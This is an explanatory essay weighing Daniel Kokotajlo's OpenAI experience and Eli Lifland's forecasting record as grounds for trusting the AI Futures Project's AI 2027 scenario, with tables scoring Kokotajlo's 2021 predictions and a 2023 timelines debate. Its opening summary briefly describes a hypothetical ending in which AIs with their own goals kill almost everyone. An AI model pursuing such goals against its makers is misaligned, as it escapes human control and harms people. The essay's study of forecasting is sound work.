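# Insider Experience and Forecasting Records as Reasons to Trust the AI Futures Project

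## The AI Futures Project and its claim to expertise

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit that forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop and affect society. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, founded it in Berkeley, California, in October 2024, originally as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and within about a year become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every mental task. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a slowdown of a few months gives researchers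 time to bring the AIs under control. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model that anyone can run on a website, substituting their own estimates where they disagree with the project's. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project announced a tentative plan to revise its dates every quarter, and the next revision followed in August. The project has also moved from forecasting into advocacy. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to hold back superintelligence until 2040, and that autumn Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee and, under subpoena, before the New York City Council.

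It is hard for outsiders to check a forecast like this before its dates arrive, so it matters a good deal who made it.

### The people and their credentials

Kokotajlo studied philosophy before he turned to AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He worked there on governance, which covers policy and planning rather than building the systems, and he focused on scenario planning. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told senators that forecasting the future of AI had been part of his job. He said he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives an earlier version of the first reason, in which he worried about how OpenAI would behave around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people at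 nearly all mental work).

The AI Futures Project emphasizes Eli Lifland's forecasting ranking, although he had also worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and helped write a software tool for probing the weaknesses of language models. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, he ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER), a platform where members assign probabilities to questions about world events. The project now lists him as second.

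The other authors have less relevant backgrounds. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and did AI safety research. Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard who specialised in AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to make the text more engaging.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) claim expertise near the start of *AI 2027*, where they wrote that their best guess drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, "experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes". Their short biographies describe Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier predictions, chiefly in an essay of August 2021, have held up, and Lifland as first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard.

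Alexander made the same case more vividly for his own readers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opens with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and the verdict "He got it all right", which Alexander retracts in the next line before listing the essay's errors. The post then recounts that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, that he became less free to speculate in public, and that he left and founded the project to write the sequel. It introduces Lifland as a superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and as first in the RAND ranking. Kokotajlo wrote the essay about a year before he joined OpenAI, so its success is not evidence of how inside knowledge affects a forecast.

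Others soon began citing the pair's credentials. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast recorded within two weeks of the launch, the host, Kevin Frazier, introduced Kokotajlo by his old employer and attributed the scenario partly to the pair's "forecasting acumen". By late 2026, the OpenAI connection was the main credential in use. Axios identified Kokotajlo by it in July, he opened his Senate testimony with it, and the headline on *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), a report on the New York hearing, grouped him with two other "ex-lab insiders".

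The authors published their reasoning in long supplements and never asked anyone to rely on their biographies alone. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* also describes drafts that went to hundreds of reviewers, independent estimates from the forecasting firm FutureSearch, and payments to critics of $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast.

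### Who did what in *AI 2027*

The division of work on the forecast shows where either kind of expertise could have entered it. Lifland described this division in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". If that date is exact, the work began while Kokotajlo was still at OpenAI. Larsen joined around the middle of 2024. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the broad narrative, and all three worked on the content throughout. Towards the end, Lifland concentrated on the forecasts of timelines (when AI will reach a stated level of ability) and takeoff (how fast it goes from automating coding to superintelligence). Dean forecast computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last.

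The year in the title of AI 2027 came from Kokotajlo, who estimated when the writing began that AGI would arrive in 2027. Lifland recalls three reasons for this estimate. The AIs of 2024 were already good at most things except long tasks, which take many steps and require noticing and correcting one's own mistakes. The companies had not yet put much training into such tasks, so a few more rounds of scaling up might be enough. And Kokotajlo expected AI to max out every benchmark he could think of by 2027, perhaps by 2026. Anyone who followed the field closely could have made these arguments from public material. If Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI added something, it was perhaps confidence in the argument, or a feel for what the companies would train next.

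Most of the numbers from Lifland, the team's ranked tournament forecaster, came after the plot had taken shape. Dean's computing estimates were ready early and went straight into the story, and the takeoff work helped to space out the milestones. But Lifland says the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, since moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. He thought the scenario plausible enough to help write it, but he did not hold the view that made it famous. He put AGI at around 2031, later than the date in the title, and a year earlier he had been thinking of the mid-2030s.

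A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened, and their mode is the single date they think most likely. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives before 2027, 20% that it arrives in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over the following decades. Their mode is 2027, but their median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Forecasts of AGI usually have this lopsided shape, because AGI can arrive only a little sooner than expected but very much later. By the time *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2028, while his mode remained 2027. His co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, and Alexander told his readers to think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Anyone who reads *AI 2027* as claiming that AGI would probably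 arrive in 2027 is attributing to Kokotajlo and his co-authors a view they did not hold when they published it.

### The milestones and the measure behind them

Since people mean different things by AGI, the project mostly forecasts narrower milestones. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's model defines this more precisely as AI coders working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, getting as much done as its human coders would without any AI. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the model, an AI reaches SAR if it meets the coding standard and its "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, matches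 that of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best. The 2025 scenario used a stricter coding milestone, the superhuman coder, equivalent to making every coder as good as the best and thirty times faster, and having thirty times as many of them. Forecast dates for AC and the superhuman coder therefore refer to different events.

The project has relied on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, to set dates for these milestones. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR collects tasks, times experts on them (or estimates the time), has the AI attempt them, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. When Lifland recorded his interview, the 50% time horizon was about 14 hours, up from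 roughly two hours a year before.

Turning such a trend into a date requires two judgements. The first is what horizon amounts to a fully automated coder. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a horizon of a month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. The second is whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, in which case the curve eventually goes to infinity. In the 2025 forecast, Lifland put 45% on steady exponential growth, 45% on something faster and 10% on something slower. For the newer model, he estimated how much harder one jump in task length was than another, without looking at the dates his estimates would produce, and fitted the curve to them as best he could. This is how a careful forecaster would proceed, but the result is still an intuition. The AI Futures Project openly says that only some of the model's settings come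 from data.

By August 2026 the team had added other ways of forecasting the date, and preferred one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2x. The AI Futures Project lists the evidence he had: a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR itself thought too low; a survey in which Anthropic's staff put it at about 4x; and a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo thus uses insiders' testimony as data and decides how much to discount it.

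### What each credential would have to show

Insider access is easy to confuse with the "inside view". Insider access means having private information from within an AI company, such as unreleased models, training plans or internal results. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, whereas one who takes the outside view asks how often similar things have happened before. Someone without private information can still take the inside view, and much of the reasoning in *AI 2027* is of that kind. Both insider access and the inside view appear in Kokotajlo's notes on the December 2025 model. He calls the model "gearsy", saying that some would call it "inside-viewy" but that he dislikes the word. He advises using such models only after taking a broader look and concluding that AGI within a decade is a serious possibility. Separately, he mentions that some private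 information, which he does not describe, pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates, though he had left OpenAI twenty months before.

Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI is a reason to trust his dates only if he learned something there that bears on them and that the public did not know. A governance researcher who forecasts for a living is well placed to hear such things, though less so than the people who train the models. What he learned must also have stayed useful, in a field that changes a great deal in a year. It was a year old when the scenario came out and well over two years old when he testified in 2026. It must also have moved his estimate in the right direction, and it may not have, because colleagues who believe in their product may pass on that belief along with the facts. Readers can check almost none of this, so they have to take his word for any private information that pushed his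 dates forward by an undisclosed amount and for undisclosed reasons.

The argument from forecasting records is easier to check than the argument from insider experience, because tournament scores and old essays are public. It assumes that the record reflects skill rather than luck, which is easier to establish for a long run of scored questions than for one striking essay. It also assumes that the skill transfers to forecasting AGI. Tournament questions are numerous and typically resolve within months, so forecasters find out when they are wrong and adjust, whereas the arrival of AGI is a single event, possibly decades away, with no earlier rounds to practise on. Finally, the forecast must be the work of the person with the record. The headline year of *AI 2027* rested on Kokotajlo's judgement, so Lifland's ranking supports it only in so far as he agreed.

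The project's position on authority has some tension in it. In explaining why it built a model, the project declines to trust the experts. It points out that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on which definition of the milestone respondents were given, and that most experts seem not to have thought hard about the question. That is a reasonable ground for preferring people who have thought about it for years, as Kokotajlo and Lifland have. But it bases trust on time spent on the question and demonstrated accuracy, and having worked at an AI company does not guarantee either.

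Kokotajlo applies the forecasting argument to himself. In December 2025 he wrote that he had learned to give his intuitions a decent amount of trust because they had worked well over the years, and he gave the 2021 essay, which he called almost entirely intuitive, as his example. His intuition when he wrote this was that AC could not be more than five years away, but he thought it was probably wrong and went mostly with the model's later date.

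## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts before and during his time at OpenAI

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) tells the story of the next five years of AI as Kokotajlo expected them to go. He later cited the essay as his reason for trusting his own intuitions. He published it on 6 August 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced AI could bring. This was more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known language model and few people outside the field had held a conversation with an AI.

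### A story written one year at a time

Kokotajlo began by writing a history of 2022. Taking that history as given, he wrote what would follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026. Most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, but he wanted each year to follow from the one before. He found this hard, had to invent a great deal, and sometimes kept a step that looked implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly. He wrote that anyone who held that against him should show a more accurate, equally detailed story that they had written in 2021.

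Kokotajlo's method was to commit to one course of events without saying how likely any part of it was, so readers can only judge how closely it resembled what happened.

Kokotajlo's forecasts about the technology and business of AI came close. He predicted that in 2022 companies would tune large models into chatbots that people would pay for because they were fun, while intellectuals dismissed them as shallow. For 2023, he predicted that the biggest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and that revenue would cover the cost within about a year. Collier (2026) compared this prediction with OpenAI's revenue, which was running at more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk. For 2024, Kokotajlo predicted that the United States and China would fight over chips with export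 controls and tariffs. Washington restricted chip exports in late 2022, so he was right about the conflict but nearly two years late on the date.

He predicted that in 2025 companies would lose interest in making models bigger and would instead make them run longer before answering, in what he called bureaucracies. In a bureaucracy, a model writes notes to itself, or several models divide up a task and check each other's work. People now call the first chain of thought and the second an agent framework. He wrote that in 2026 "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots and no visible effect yet on world economic growth.

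He told Collier that he reached his forecasts by asking what the obvious next steps were for the technology of 2021. A model that predicts text can learn to write it, and so become a chatbot. A chatbot can improve its answers by working through problems in writing, and from there it can search the web and take on longer tasks. He forecast the size of the models by extrapolating trends from the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. He thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

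### What he got wrong

Kokotajlo's largest error concerns propaganda, which takes up much of his forecasts for 2024 and 2026. He imagined political campaigns training AI on whatever measurably shifts opinion, and governments and platforms using it to censor. By 2026 in his forecast, the internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program and social network. Little of this happened. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo's usual explanation was that governments and companies had been slower to misuse the technology than he feared, but he told Collier that he was no longer sure of it. He suggested another explanation, that he saw technology companies moderating content with a left-wing slant in 2021, assumed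 the habit would grow, and did not foresee that it would go out of fashion. He also thinks nobody outside the companies and the bot farms can measure how much AI influences opinion, so he has not entirely given up the prediction.

The second error was his forecast that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry would have had time to build new plants, known as fabs. Instead, the shortage got worse and nearly all the new plants ran late. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo rejected this as a general pattern. He had also written that self-driving cars were not coming soon, and if anything he thought he had underestimated how quickly people would take up AI, since he put the number talking to chatbots in 2026 in the billions.

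I think his third miss is the most instructive for *AI 2027*, because he correctly predicted that language models would become agents but was wrong about how. He thought they would learn by playing games. The breakthrough in his story is an AI that matches human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. An AI named Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but it had little to do with the agents that followed, which companies built by training models on mathematics, programming and web research. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, and admitted to Collier that a rough calculation would have shown him that this costs a lot and earns little. Writing software became the first widely useful work for agents, but the essay's only example of it is an assistant that builds someone a personal website.

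### Grading the essay

The fullest attempt to score the essay is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which a user called Jonny posted in February 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk and forecasting. He went through the sections for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and pulled out every statement that he could reasonably treat as a prediction, 35 in all. He then scored each on two scales that the research firm Arb had used to assess famous futurists. On correctness, 0 means unambiguously wrong, 1 means ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 means unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

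- 1: people already generally knew it
- 2: experts agreed on it
- 3: speculative, but in line with the trend
- 4: ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

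The bottom row of the original table lists 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, which is a misprint, since the yearly rows add up to 9 and 7. The yearly counts also give a mean correctness of 1.34 out of 2 (47 points over 35 predictions), while the post reports 1.43. The mean falls each year, from 1.67 to 1.40 to 1.13. Some decline is to be expected, because each year of the story is further from 2021 and builds on the invented years before it.

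Jonny was most impressed by the claim about revenue covering training costs and by the claims that companies would not train anything substantially bigger in 2024 and that the largest training run that year would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. After a commenter corrected him, he compared the 5 × 10²⁵ figure with Grok-2, a 2024 model from Musk's company xAI, which took about 3 × 10²⁵. He rated every wrong prediction at 3 or more for difficulty, so Kokotajlo had not missed any easy ones. Jonny had the impression that the technical claims did better than the social ones and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

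Arb multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a score it called smartness, with a maximum of 10. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. Arb had given the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov 2.50, with a mean correctness of 0.82. Jonny himself called this comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about three.

Jonny scored the 35 predictions in roughly an hour, relying mostly on intuition and an occasional quick search. He changed several correctness scores after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who was then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not check every prediction carefully and does not endorse all the scores. Kokotajlo did not write the story as a list of questions to be settled later, so the results also depend on which statements Jonny counted as predictions. "The hype is building" has the same weight as the estimate of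 computing power.

Other readers have scored the same predictions differently. Jonny ranked the prediction that models would not get much bigger in 2024 among the most impressive hits, but Collier listed it as wrong because companies did train some bigger models that year. Jonny counted the prediction that the hype would fade in 2024 among the worst misses, but a commenter replied that it had seemed exactly right. When Jonny had an AI model grade the predictions, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale with a maximum of 2, though the model could not search the web.

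So the 54% figure could easily have been noticeably higher or lower, and there is little to compare it with. Scoring other forecasts from 2021 the same way would make the figure more meaningful and help show how much of the record is luck. The essay is still impressive for its date, but it is better evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading than that he can predict how society will respond to them, and *AI 2027* depends on both.

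### What he believed before OpenAI hired him

Kokotajlo wrote all this as an outsider, roughly 6 to 18 months before he joined OpenAI. The range is wide because his own project's records give both early and late 2022 as his hiring date.

Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter who was deciding how far Kokotajlo's essay should count in favour of *AI 2027*, asked whether he had shown unusual foresight or had simply written down what well-informed people already assumed. Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the essay seemed about right to them. He also argued that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things before others do, and then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. That is a real skill, but it gives less of an advantage now that so many people are watching AI, which was the worry behind Thane's question.

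Lifland collected Kokotajlo's past estimates in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The list shows how much his dates moved before and after he first had private information.

| Date of the estimate | Median for AGI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Lifland's inference from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Lifland's inference from a 40% chance by 2040 |
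| November 2020 | 2030 | About a 50% chance that the "point of no return" comes by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Kokotajlo's later recollection of his view when he wrote the essay |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | His view on joining OpenAI, by one account |
| December 2022 | 2027 | His view once at OpenAI |
| November 2023 | 2027 | When AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2024 | 2027 | A 50% chance of AGI within about three years |

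The pattern is clear even though the definitions differ from row to row and the first two dates are guesses from a single probability. Kokotajlo's median moved about forty years earlier while he was an outsider, with half of that shift in 2020 alone. It moved another two years earlier after he joined OpenAI. In a review he added under *What 2026 looks like* in December 2022, he wrote that most of the recent change came from public information and not from what he had seen at the company. If that is right, inside knowledge accounts for less than half of the two-year shift. By February 2025, ten months after he resigned, his median was back to 2028.

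The same review shows that the outline of *AI 2027* predates his job at OpenAI. In August 2021 he had drafted part of a chapter for 2027 in which AI takes over, with a singularity (runaway technological change driven by AI) following by 2029 at the latest. He left it out of the essay because he found the takeover hard to write and wanted to publish the rest. He mentioned it in 2022 because he suspected that readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more were agreeing with a story that implied a much earlier date. Nobody could check the draft's forecast in 2025, though it bears more directly on *AI 2027* than the published chapters do. Those chapters cover ordinary progress, which Kokotajlo considers easier to predict. When Collier asked how much the essay should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He said the newer scenario looked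 fewer years ahead but covered more technological transitions.

### The 2023 debate with Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil

Kokotajlo made his most detailed public forecast as an OpenAI employee in *AI Timelines*, in November 2023. Habryka brought him together with Cotra and with Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, for three hours of written discussion. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on AI timelines. Habryka asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. Companies might take longer to hand the jobs over to AI.

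Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same kind of model, which Cotra had originally built and others had extended. It estimates how much computing power training a transformative AI would take and when a company will have that much, and it counts better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Kokotajlo had compared about half a dozen approaches in 2020 and thought this one the best. Although he was the only insider in the discussion, he was reasoning mainly from a model that outsiders had published.

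Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about how much more training AI needed. Kokotajlo thought companies could do nearly all of it on short tasks and add a small amount on long ones. Cotra had come to agree with much of this, but she pointed out that models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She thought both weaknesses were fixable, but that each would probably take time to fix. She was also struck by how slowly useful products had arrived. She gave about a 25% chance that AI would reach the 99% mark within the three or four years in which companies could still grow their training runs just by spending more, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. She said the gap between 25% and 50% amounts to a single bit of evidence, which makes it very hard to argue about.

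Erdil doubted the whole approach. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think this sort of model had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra, but if it had not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years. He was also wary of arguments that lead to wild conclusions, since he could tell a persuasive story for either side.

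Cotra and Erdil both objected that Kokotajlo had left little room for delay. He replied that people who forecast a project by imagining its steps one by one should add time, because they underestimate how long it will take, but that adding time to a trend line makes no sense. For his own forecast, he could easily picture AGI in 2025, and because things take longer than he expects, he used a rule of thumb and doubled the wait, which gave him his median of 2027 while at OpenAI.

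Kokotajlo drew on his experience at OpenAI, where he had moved from governance to a capabilities team, which works on making models more powerful, although he was doing safety research there. He estimated that his team could go about ten times faster with an AI that did the work of a remote engineer. He also said he could see plenty of ways to improve the algorithms but was reluctant to go into detail, and he suggested that somebody "without secrecy concerns" sketch what a company would build by 2030. Cotra and Erdil could not test the part of his case that he kept private. He used to assume that at least one company would eagerly pursue the fastest route to AGI, but he now thought that the companies' lack of conviction and the tedium of the work might slow progress more than a shortage of computing power. He did not say whether he had learned this at OpenAI.

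To clarify the disagreement, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario in six stages. Each participant then estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would be if they saw each stage happen.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 reads the screen and operates a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
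| 2 | Third quarter of 2024 | Its maker turns it into an agent that works in the background, and it is as big a sensation as ChatGPT | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Third quarter of 2025 | Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and researchers at AI companies get about twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
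| 5 | Early 2026 | AI does almost all the research at its parent company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil went from 30% to 95% because of how he interpreted stage 5. He could hardly imagine an AI doing almost all the work of an AI company without already being AGI. If the AI could automate only the research, he said, he might barely change his mind.

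### How the three forecasts have held up

The first assessments of the debate came about a year later, around January 2025. Ryan Greenblatt thought Kokotajlo looked "somewhat too aggressive" about 2024, though not by a huge amount, and that progress had been substantially faster than Erdil had pictured. For example, Erdil had imagined an AI company earning about $30 billion a year in ten years, and OpenAI appeared on track to reach that figure in about three. Greenblatt's estimate had moved to about halfway between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's.

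Kokotajlo answered that the six stages were a thought experiment and that his median had been 2027, about a year later than the scenario's ending. But he had said at the time that people would be able to compare the scenario with events as they unfolded. Tests of AI agents had improved faster in 2024 than he expected, and big new models had come more slowly, so he kept his date, while Cotra and Erdil moved closer to it. Cotra had seen agents improve almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks lasting a few hours, and she shortened her estimate substantially, though she had again overestimated how useful they would be to anyone but programmers. Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30.

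In 2026 the participants returned to the scenario. Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, some months late, except that models still did not learn continuously from their work. Erdil thought that he had meant something more impressive by stage 4 than what had happened, but conceded that he had consistently underestimated the pace of progress. One commenter found that the stages fitted well if every interval since November 2023 were made 1.7 times as long. Stretching the remaining stages by the same factor puts the last one in mid-2028, although later stages could easily slip by more than earlier ones.

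Kokotajlo's median forecast for remote jobs is November 2027, and the other two forecasters' medians are much later, so it is too early to tell which of the three was right. He predicted the pace of the first three years more accurately than Erdil did, though the one scenario he wrote out in detail was too fast. OpenAI should not get the credit for his lead over Erdil, because his views already compared well in 2020, before he joined the company. Cotra said during the debate that he was one of a small number of people whose recorded views that year were clearly more correct than her own, both on how companies would build powerful AI and on how quickly.

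## What access to an AI company's private information adds to a forecast

Kokotajlo's views compared well with other people's before OpenAI hired him, but the job could have improved them. Employees of an AI company learn things that outsiders learn late or never. They use new models before release, and sometimes models that the company never releases. They know how the company trains its models, including what it tried and dropped. They hear its plans, such as what it will train next and with how much computing power. They also know what their colleagues expect, which can differ from what executives tell the public.

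Kokotajlo's governance work probably gave him a good view of the company's plans and his colleagues' expectations. He had less need to know how model training worked, at least until he moved to a capabilities team.

His most specific public remarks about the companies concern what people there expect. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded after *AI 2027* came out, he said the scenario seems less wild to people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind than to everyone else, because many of them expect something like it, though opinion inside the companies varies a lot. He said the companies planned to automate AI research first so that everything afterwards would go faster, and that security staff had told him the Chinese government had probably already broken into the companies' systems. He did not trace any of this to his own time at OpenAI. He credited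 the security claims to conversations with experts inside and outside the companies, which a journalist with good contacts could also have had. The remarks are also more relevant to the events in *AI 2027* than to its dates.

When Kokotajlo resigned, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, risking equity worth millions of dollars. His refusal left him free to criticise the company, but it did not give him the right to publish what he had learned there. People who join AI companies normally sign a separate confidentiality agreement that continues to bind them after they leave, and trade secret law protects the most valuable information in any case. He can still let private information influence his probabilities, as he said it had in December 2025.

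### Shlegeris's crystal ball

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how much people learn from access to an AI company's private information. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which he drafted and his colleague Anders edited, compares taking a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that usually comes with it, to having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know *n* months from now. Judging only by how much he would learn that helps make AI go well, his median guess was that the two would be equally useful if *n* were 2.5. The company staff he had asked gave a similar median, though he had not surveyed them properly and said he would like someone to do so.

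Shlegeris is unusually well informed for an outsider. He hears the rumours, talks to company researchers all the time, and is occasionally told things that sound like leaks of important secrets. Someone who only reads the news would gain much more from the job than he would. Since resigning, Kokotajlo has been in roughly Shlegeris's position, so the figure applies fairly well to him.

The figure is small partly because employees learn little about rival companies and their own company keeps some things from them. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee closes more than half the gap between someone like him and the chief executive.

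He thinks safety work is the most important area in which employees know much more than outsiders. Outsiders know very little about character training, in which a company shapes a model's personality and values, or about how companies combine safety training with the training that makes models more capable. Employees also see how the company reacts to evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

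He ranks early knowledge of new models below this. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. But competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Employees also get surprised. Nobody, including the people who had worked on ChatGPT, seems to have foreseen how the public would react to it.

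Shlegeris puts algorithms and model designs last. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones and reveal a lot about how companies train them, and he thinks most design secrets make no difference to safety. He allows a few exceptions, all of them now public. For example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them.

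Unreleased models and new training methods directly affect when AI will automate research, so knowing about them helps a forecaster more than knowing the details of character training, which hardly affect it. Shlegeris thinks employees usually have only a small lead over the public on such models and methods. The lead varies, though. An employee might learn nothing in a typical half-year that would change a forecast, but one who heard about o1 in late 2023 learned of a new way to improve models most of a year before the public did.

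Shlegeris expected the advantage of having private information to shrink for a while and then grow, perhaps by a lot. A company whose AIs speed up its own research, and which is confident that it is ahead, has less reason to release its best models. Companies also increasingly sell finished products that obscure how the underlying model behaves. And if progress speeds up, outsiders who are two months behind will miss more of it. Laws such as California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally, could reduce the advantage. Shlegeris thought that outsiders knew enough at the time to make reasonable decisions, but that companies might be most secretive when information mattered most.

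### How old Kokotajlo's knowledge was

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, about a year before *AI 2027* came out. On Shlegeris's estimate, a well-connected outsider would have caught up with him by about the beginning of July 2024. That estimate is based on an average, so it could mislead if Kokotajlo had known one secret that stayed private much longer. The longest delay among Shlegeris's examples is ten months, for o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. If Kokotajlo had heard about o1 while he was there, that might have helped him for a few months, but anyone could use it by the time the scenario came out.

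Knowledge of how a company makes decisions probably stays useful for longer. Kokotajlo saw how OpenAI's managers weighed safety against speed, which could well have informed the parts of *AI 2027* where a company's leaders choose between slowing down and racing on. That knowledge helps much less in deciding whether to forecast 2027 or 2031.

The project based its dates on data much more recent than Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. METR published its time horizon method in early 2025 and has kept testing new models since. For the April 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it called the time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. Until that revision, Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate it grows about 50-fold between April 2024 and November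 2026, so by then Kokotajlo's memory of what OpenAI's models could do in April 2024 was of little use as a measurement.

The public series also has a weakness because it mostly tracks what companies choose to release. When METR (2026) updated its method in January, it reported that time horizons had grown through 2025 at a rate consistent with the historical trend. Something had already changed inside Anthropic by then, but METR learned this only after seeing the company's internal data.

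### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's R&D, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

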